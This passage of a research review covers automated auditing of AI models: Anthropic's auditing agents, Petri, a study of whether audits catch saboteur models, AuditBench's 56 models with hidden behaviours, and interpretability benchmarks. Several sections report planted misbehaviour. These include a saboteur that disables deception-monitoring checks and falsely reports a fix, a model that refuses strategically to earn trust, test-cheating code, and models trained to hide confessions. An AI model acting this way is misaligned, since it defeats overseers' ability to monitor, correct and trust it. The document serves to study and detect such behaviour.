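Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator won the hidden-objective game 13 per cent of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. An agent that notices the chocolate, for example, might spend the rest of its run on what the model writes about food and never look for what the recipes have in common with the model's other quirks. To address this, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and added an outer loop, itself an agent, to pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

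Pooling probably helps in two ways. Separate runs can fix on different ideas, and several unrelated quirks side by side suggest a common cause more readily than one quirk does. More attempts also mean more chances to succeed. If each of k independent runs has a 13 per cent chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.87^k

which is 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. Extra attempts alone could thus account for the whole gain, but only if the outer loop can recognise the right answer when most of the reports in front of it are wrong.

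The successes depended on interpretability tools and semantic search, which had also led the human teams to the documents. Semantic search is a narrow tool. The general model thought of a useful query and recognised that a document about reward models could explain a strange omelette.

Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent, so the 42 per cent may overstate how well the agent would do on a fault its developers have never seen, despite the steps Anthropic took against overfitting. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which a person taking notes would not. A tool that helps the agent may therefore be less useful to a human auditor, and vice versa.

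### Building a test, and searching without one

The second agent, the evaluation agent, starts from a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy. It designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows that behaviour, then analyses the results. To check these tests, Anthropic used models with and without an implanted behaviour. In 88 per cent of runs, the agent's test distinguished the two. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which are also the ones people are most likely to miss on their own.

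The third agent has no description to work from. Anthropic built this *red-teaming* agent, which provokes a model to expose its faults, for its assessment of the Claude 4 models. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and collects the ones that look worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person then had to review a large number of suspicious transcripts, so the results are of practical value only to someone with time for that review.

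The behaviours that researchers plant may not resemble the faults that real training produces, which limits what any of the three results can establish. However, the red-teaming agent also found at least one behaviour that nobody had planted, which Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4, where long conversations drift towards gratitude and mysticism. By July 2025, Anthropic was also evaluating its production models with several complex tests that the evaluation agent had built.

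### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that lets other people run audits like the red-teaming agent's. Meridian Labs now develops it with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, and documents the current version in *Inspect Petri*.

Petri gives three roles to language models. The *auditor* designs and conducts the audit, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores what happened. An audit begins with a *seed*, a short description of a situation to explore. One of the more than 170 built-in seeds concerns flattery towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. It then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. It can also invent software tools for the target and the results they return,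 so that the target appears to be working inside the systems of a company when those systems don't exist. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.

The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. It cites specific messages to justify each score. A full run takes a few hours. The person running the audit chooses the seeds and dimensions, or writes new ones, and can give the auditor files of specialist knowledge and advice on method.

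This procedure consists almost entirely of open-ended language. The auditor needs a general model's wide knowledge to play a manic patient in one audit and a company's file system in the next. This supports the breadth version of the general-model requirement better than anything in the work on vision neurons does. Petri does not support the single-model version, because its three roles can go to three different models. In the documentation's example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge.

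Much of Petri's development has gone into making its audits believable, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to counter evaluation awareness. Two months later, Anthropic studied how easily Petri's transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments makes them more convincing. The current version has an optional filter in which another model rates how realistic the auditor's messages are. Prefilling, which worked well for the human teams in 2025, is now off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

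Meridian Labs had released version 3.0.9 of Petri by May 2026. An earlier release in the series fixed a problem caused by using a safety-trained general model as the judge. The judge sometimes refused to score a transcript, presumably because of its harmful content, and the refusal crashed the program. Petri now keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank.

Petri explores many behaviours at once, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures a single one, much as the evaluation agent did. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and Bloom generates tests for it without needing human-labelled examples. Meridian Labs now offers Petri Bloom, a version that runs such tests with Petri's auditor and target.

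### Can an audit catch a saboteur?

Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help develop the next ones by writing research code, monitoring other agents and assessing newly trained models. A model with the goal of harming the company could do so in any of these jobs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether an audit before release would detect such a model.

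The researchers used five models, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign. To make the other three, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic and recorded how it responded to tasks from the company's real internal use. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained on what remained. The instruction was to sabotage subtly for two of these models and to do as much damage as possible for the third. They also trained one of the two subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company violate safety commitments. They call all three saboteurs overt because none was trained to evade an audit.

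Anthropic's internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for both benign models.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, the auditor asked the target to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The target disabled the functions that check for deception and self-preservation by making them return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

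Without Bowman, the agent would have caught only the saboteur trained for maximum damage. It had elicited the necessary evidence against the other two, and its summaries and scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. All five models misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, so a few clear cases of sabotage barely moved the averages, and the overall summary left them out. Bowman found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was especially helpful.

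The right answer can be present and still go unrecognised, as can also happen when an outer loop pools investigators' reports. This failure may be easier to fix than a failure to find evidence. Bowman's method was simple enough that a better scaffold might imitate part of it, for example by sending the highest-scoring transcripts to a fresh model for comparison. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the baseline had been the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

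A model that did only slightly worse work than it was capable of would be harder to catch, because each instance would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively. The saboteurs in the test also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

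In another transcript, an employee with no authority to do so ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur refused. In its reasoning, it mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage, considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust that it could use later. Someone who saw only the reply would have taken the refusal for good behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that models that acquired such a goal in some other way might not write it down so plainly.

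### Audits before release in late 2026

Auditing agents are now a routine part of Anthropic's releases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's newest models, released on 9 November, are a single underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Developers publish a *system card* with each model to report on its abilities and risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers topics from this release's system card, including an automated behavioural audit, behaviour during pilot use, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and an examination of the model's internals.

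*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the method as Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview. An investigator model conducted 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, and a separate judge scored the target on roughly 30 dimensions. The investigator could do most of what Petri's auditor does. It could also have the target write in roles other than the assistant's, a technique that had revealed the secret in the 2025 game.

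Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare one model with another. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons suit the method, because the meaning of a score in the saboteur test depended heavily on which model it was compared with. In a system card from early 2026, Anthropic lists "autonomous follow-up" investigations, which suggests that agents also pursue some of the audit's leads themselves.

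A second agent now checks the transcripts the first one produces. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card's description of the process. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript for signs of particular internal states, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

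These figures make the behavioural scores harder to interpret. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious chance to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days and covered one environment. If the result holds more widely, an audit that the model recognises will make it look better behaved than it is in use, however capable the auditing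 agent is.

People still do much of the work. They wrote the 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview by hand, so the breadth of the search depended partly on what they thought to include. They also pilot each model before release. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic lists informal reports from this pilot use alongside monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data and Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic also did a further assessment of Mythos Preview before using it inside the company, where a model that sabotages work could do harm long before any public release.

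The last step is to interpret the evidence. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. He describes the company's decisions about risk thresholds as informal judgement, in which it collects a large amount of data and then makes up its mind. No published audit score determines in advance whether a model is safe to release.

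## Which tools help an auditing agent, and why do good tools go unused?

Anthropic tested its first auditing agents on a handful of models with planted faults. A tool that exposes one fault may not help find another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of targets. It consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours, plus an investigator agent that can be given different tools. The agent can always chat with the target, so its success rate with chat alone is the baseline for judging every other tool.

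### Fourteen behaviours, four versions of each

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, and play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only in contexts that suggest it is generating training data.

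The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen PRISM-4 behave this way. The model then behaves as the documents describe when it is told it is PRISM-4.

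Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. An automated attacker extracted admissions, and another model rewrote those answers to remove them. The researchers trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confess less. With two ways of implanting a behaviour and two ways of concealing it, each behaviour has four versions.

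The benchmark's results have changed since its release. In the first version, about 11 per cent of the KTO training examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer, and some models learned to add invented user replies to their own answers. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The March 2026 blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues gives the older figures, such as about 37 per cent for the agent with chat alone, which was corrected to 35.5 per cent.

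### The investigator

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It keeps a research log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. It is instructed to run controlled comparisons between a suspected trigger, a close neighbour of that trigger and a neutral request. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them captures it. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

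This is easier than a real audit because the agent knows that somebody has planted a behaviour, and it succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

### Which tools raised the success rate

Three of the tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant. Two come from the 2025 auditing game: *prefilling* the target's answer, and *user sampling*, which has the target write the user's turn. The third, *text completion*, has the target continue raw text without the chat format.

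Each of the three also has a *scaffolded* version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts. The agent can give it a hint about what to explore. The tool runs all the prompts on the target and returns each one with its result.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
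| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The auxiliary model is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the large gain from scaffolding does not come from a more capable model. The same small model did much better when a fixed procedure made it write many varied prompts than when it could choose whether to use the technique. The number of tests probably helped too, since a single call gives the agent up to 100 tests and uses almost none of its 25,000-token limit, which excludes tool outputs.

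Within these averages, success rates differed greatly between the two ways of implanting a behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on transcript-trained models. The document-trained models learned their behaviour from plain text, which may be why they reveal it when they continue plain text. Transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest targets. On these, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

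Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or changed the target's activations. They were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and two kinds of *steering*. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the target writes, for example one that pushes it towards honesty. On the easiest targets, document-trained models with SFT, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, while the other four averaged about 51 per cent. On transcript-trained models with SFT, the white-box tools made almost no difference, and on KTO models they lowered success by three to four points.

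A better-built white-box tool can help an agent much more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that finds the honesty pattern from new example pairs and applies it differently. On document-trained models, the agent succeeded 83 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with at most 39 per cent with the original tool and 44 per cent without steering. The test did not include transcript-trained models, where most tools fail. Still, it shows that AuditBench ranks particular implementations of tools, and that its ranking is little evidence of what activations can reveal in principle.

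*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another new tool, a small trained add-on for Llama that makes fine-tuned versions of the model describe what they have learned. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with this add-on, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the older figures. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89 per cent). So in many of the failed runs, the target could probably have given the agent the answer.

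### Measuring the tool without the agent

A tool can produce good evidence about a hidden behaviour without making the agent more likely to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To detect it, they had to measure the tools separately from the agent, so they devised two static tests.

In the first test, the researchers collected a tool's outputs on fixed inputs and gave them all to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt. The model made ten guesses about the target model's behaviour, with no chance to experiment. In the second, easier test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the true behaviour along with one output at a time and judged whether that output would point an uninformed auditor in the right direction. The researchers then counted the target models for which at least a tenth of the outputs met this standard.

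Comparing the tests helps locate a failure. If a tool does well only when the judge already knows the answer, it produces relevant evidence that is hard to turn into a hypothesis. If Haiku can guess the behaviour from the tool's outputs in one pass but the agent with the same tool cannot, the agent is using the tool badly. Some tools did well in the static tests without improving the agent's results.

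The separation is only approximate because the inputs differed. The static test of the sparse autoencoder used a single question, "What is your goal?", while the agent's version of the tool covered 50 prompts. The researchers also used static tests to tune the tools, which would tend to make them look better in those tests.

### Underuse and distraction

The simplest cause of the gap is that agents often don't use helpful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals some behaviours of document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found them in only about 15 per cent of runs. The agent also used prefilling poorly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

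The agent's instructions may partly explain why good tools go unused. The agent is told not to use turns on a tool just because the tool exists. An agent that doesn't know which tools are useful may take this otherwise sensible advice as a reason to keep chatting.

The agent has the opposite problem with noisy tools, which it relies on too much. The Petri tool let it read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations from an earlier automated audit. In runs where it read them, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours.

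Petri did help with one behaviour that develops over several turns: the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering also distracted the agent, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them.

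### When a clue is enough, and when it isn't

The third cause is that the agent fails to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. Two cases with the same sparse-autoencoder tool show how much this failure depends on the behaviour being audited.

The first target is sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT. The tool runs the target on 50 general prompts and lists the most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes features that concern only grammar or formatting, and positions where the remaining features share no theme. For this target, the list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. With this list, the agent asked about AI policy, found that the target's scepticism was specific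 to AI, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

Other tools did better on the same target. The activation oracle led to 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion led to 15 each. This target was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter that removes incoherent features, so the result may overstate how well the autoencoder works.

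The second target cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a real solution. The autoencoder again found the right subject, with a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked the target general questions about puzzles and coding, but it missed the behaviour because it did not give the target an impossible problem with visible tests.

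In the regulation case, knowing the subject was almost enough, because anyone who asks this model about AI laws will see its bias. Knowing only that the fault concerns programming is less helpful, because a programming assistant can go wrong in many ways. An auditor still has to think of cheating and then devise a task that would expose it.

Plain English evidence can fail in the same way. One target becomes much peppier as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

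The clearest success came from scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation. The model that favours Anthropic researchers produced users who worked at Anthropic, so the tool's output contained the trigger for the bias. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with SFT. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

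### The hard job

Of an agent's six jobs, making test inputs benefited most from a fixed procedure. Agents failed mainly at proposing hypotheses and choosing the next experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues think finding the right hypothesis among many possibilities is harder than checking one.

Khan and colleagues found almost the reverse with HYVE, whose backbones usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but failed when testing them. This is probably because HYVE is given the component it has to explain, while an auditing agent starts with a whole model and no indication of where the fault lies.

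A study from another field separates these steps more cleanly. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The agents could raise, lower or block any gene, observe the effects and then name the fault. The researchers could simulate every experiment under every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from the others. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91 per cent of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions.

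To find out why, the researchers gave seven language models logs of past sessions to interpret. When the researchers supplied two possible faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld these expected results, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent. The models could find and interpret the decisive result in a long log, but they had trouble working out what results each fault would produce.

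An auditor of the cheating programmer has to reason in the same way. It needs to predict what a model that cheats on tests would do with an unsolvable problem, and how an honest model would differ. An auditor that can't predict this will struggle to choose a good experiment, or to interpret an informative one if it happens to run it.

Gogleva and colleagues found a problem similar to the distraction seen in AuditBench. When two explanations predicted nearly the same result, the models recognised that the evidence was uninformative only 30 to 53 per cent of the time. They usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. A backbone that does this will do worse as its tools return more irrelevant material, unless something filters it first.

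The gap may not be permanent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak backbone by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

### Can planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer to score against, but it creates problems of its own.

The planted behaviour may be too weak to find. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every target showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B by a clear margin. Only seven passed. The proportion may differ for the larger Llama models used in the main AuditBench results, but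 the agent may have missed some behaviours because the targets seldom showed them.

Planted behaviours can also be unusually easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and keeps only the dominant direction of change. This isolates the planted behaviour because fine-tuning concentrates its effects in that direction. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not be so concentrated, and an auditor might have no earlier version of the model to compare.

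How easily the tools can read a trained behaviour depends heavily on the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. But the tools' success still varied widely between methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. Quirks were often among the hardest to read when they were worked into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

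They also trained student models on the outputs of the first ones. The students showed their quirks as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles identified the quirk only 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. All these models have only one or two billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. The experiment does show that a tool can work much better on one model than on another that behaves similarly.

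Side effects of training can distort the comparison in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found two models that showed the same planted behaviour about 71 per cent of the time, although one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens revealed more about the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A tool may therefore look poor because training damaged the model it was tested on. AuditBench tested only three of its retrained models for the ability to follow instructions, and they kept about 95 per cent of Llama's ability.

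The most direct test of whether the tools work on natural behaviours is to try them on some. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 explained a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. An investigator agent tried different edits to the prompt. Renaming the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error rate from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30, because Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

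The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could call a tool up to five times but could not run the experiment. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with agents from other companies and after a night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5.

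Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the cause of the behaviour lies. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as AI regulation, so an agent can find it by looking for what is out of place. The cause of Gemma's error was already in the prompt, and the task was to identify which part of the prompt mattered. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoders' outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

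A defender of these tools could object that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, whereas this test supplied the hypothesis and required only a judgement of whether it was true. Karvonen and colleagues respond that in each of the four published cases where natural language autoencoders suggested why a model had behaved strangely, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. The test also covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and an auditor could simply run the edit in those cases. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example when a model suspects it is being tested but never mentions it. However, researchers have no known answers to score the tools against in such cases.

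## Does choosing its own experiments make an agent's explanations better?

Each extra round of experiments takes time and money, which is worthwhile only if the agent's explanations are better than those a one-pass system would write from a fixed set of results. MAIA's labels were better than MILAN's, but MAIA also had a far more capable model, so that comparison cannot isolate the value of experimenting. A cleaner test gives both systems the same model and lets only one of them choose its experiments. Haklay and colleagues ran such a test on circuits in language models and found little difference. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, reports a clear gain from experimenting on individual features.

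### Six circuits with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues used six circuits that researchers had already taken apart by hand.

| Task | Target model | What the model has to do | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Name the person who receives the drink | 18 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | 12 |
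| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Add the "O" to "CE" after reading "The Chief Executive Officer" | 8 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Give the colour of one object from a list | 27 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 61 |

The agent, the same one that investigated head 9.9, explains one component at a time. Its instructions require patching, because observing a head cannot show whether the model's answer depends on it. After the last component, another prompt has the agent's model group the components by function. The one-pass system also runs on Claude Opus 4.1.

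The agent and a system that chose no experiments scored about the same when GPT-5 judged their explanations against the experts', and both looked competitive with the experts.

Both systems used the same strong general model, so the tie is not evidence that a narrower model could do the work. The tie is relevant to only one of the agent's six jobs, choosing the next experiment. Even for that job, it is evidence against the agent only if a better explanation would have scored higher, and Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that it would.

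### How good are the human labels?

Published labels are hypotheses, and some fit badly. Experts had called one attention head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but it did so in only 42 per cent of cases.

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of the same kind. Experts labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the right box and copy its name to the end of the sentence. The two systems disagreed with this label for several heads, so Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Head 15.5 behaved as described and attended most strongly to the correct object 90 per cent of the time. Head 24.5 attended most strongly to the correct object only 17 per cent of the time, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66 per cent of the examples. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly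 to the correct object in more than half of the examples. An agent that described head 24.5 accurately would get a lower score for disagreeing with the experts' label. The experts' groups also overlap, and head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups in this circuit, so a system that puts each head in one group can't fully match them.

Even the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, the best-studied of the six, looks less settled on re-examination. *MURANO* (2026), which introduces software for running interpretability experiments, describes a new test of the circuit's three name movers. When the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, replacing these three did the most damage to the right answer, as the published account predicts. But replacing all three outputs with their averages did not reduce the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong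 names, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. GPT-2 is known to have backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, which probably explains the result. Still, a head can copy the name without being necessary for the answer, and a short label can easily blur that distinction. Human experts and agents both depend on the usual evidence for a head's role, which includes patching and ablation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that this evidence can lead to confident but misleading conclusions.

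Comparing only final labels also leaves out how a system reached them. The published label for head 9.9 doesn't include companies, so the agent gets no credit for the experiments in which the head did not respond to them. A lucky guess also scores as well as a tested conclusion. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing a key advantage of the agent, but their scoring did not directly reward it. Khan and colleagues mention that other researchers have begun to build agents that check a finding against its code, data and evidence.

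### Did Claude already know the answers?

A good score is weak evidence of an agent's ability if the model has already seen the answers. When Haklay and colleagues tested Claude's memory of the Mary-and-John circuit, it correctly listed all three name movers, all four heads that suppress the repeated name and all four induction heads, which detect repeated patterns. Its only visible mistake was to add two heads to the group that detects duplicates. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately. A judge familiar with the published account may reward explanations for using the same terms as well as for matching its substance, and the one-pass system's label for head 9.9 contained the term "name mover".

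These signs are easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during an investigation that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though Claude could recite them.

A model can also guess well without remembering the answer. When the researchers asked Claude several times about the entity-tracking circuit, it said each time that it didn't know of one, then sketched how such a circuit would have to work: it would link each object to its box, store the link, look up the box in the question and copy out the object. This is broadly what the human researchers had found. Well-studied circuits are few and their tasks are simple, so a knowledgeable model has a good chance of guessing correctly. Khan and colleagues left the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark of small transformers because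 they worried that models would recall it.

To find out how far Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

At α = 0 the system receives real data, and at α = 1 it receives only noise. If Claude were repeating the published circuit from memory, the noise should hardly affect its accuracy. The researchers ran both systems on the Mary-and-John circuit at seven noise levels, three times each. Accuracy barely changed at the lower levels but fell substantially for both systems once α passed 0.7.

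The fall rules out that Claude was only reciting from memory. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may have detected the real pattern despite the noise. As a hypothetical example of the second case, suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to "cabbage". At α = 0.7, "cabbage" has about 0.63 and "Mary" still has 0.27. In the next sentence, the shuffle moves the probability to a different random word, but the recipient's name again gets about 0.27, so the pattern is still visible over ten sentences.

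The experiment also does not rule out that the agent combines memory with evidence. Its instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that had memorized the answer might follow this instruction and describe the noise when the data contain nothing else, but still use its memory to interpret cleaner data.

### Scoring groups of heads without human labels

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. It assumes that if two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Each head has two sets of weights that matter here. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The researchers swap each set separately, measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, and define the distance between heads h₁ and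 h₂ as

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the original distribution P and the distribution Q after the swap, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

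Suppose the model originally gives Mary a probability of 0.9 and John 0.1, and that swapping two heads' KQ weights changes this to 0.5 each. M is then 0.7 for Mary and 0.3 for John. The divergence is about 0.15, and its square root is about 0.38. If swapping the OV weights changes nothing, the distance between the heads is (0.38 + 0) / 2 = 0.19. The researchers ran these swaps on 40 examples for each task.

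The distances make it possible to score a system's grouping of the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's *silhouette* is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75, so it fits its group well. If a system had put it in the other group, a and b would swap and the score would be −0.75. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads.

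| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent: mean (best run) | One-pass: mean (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
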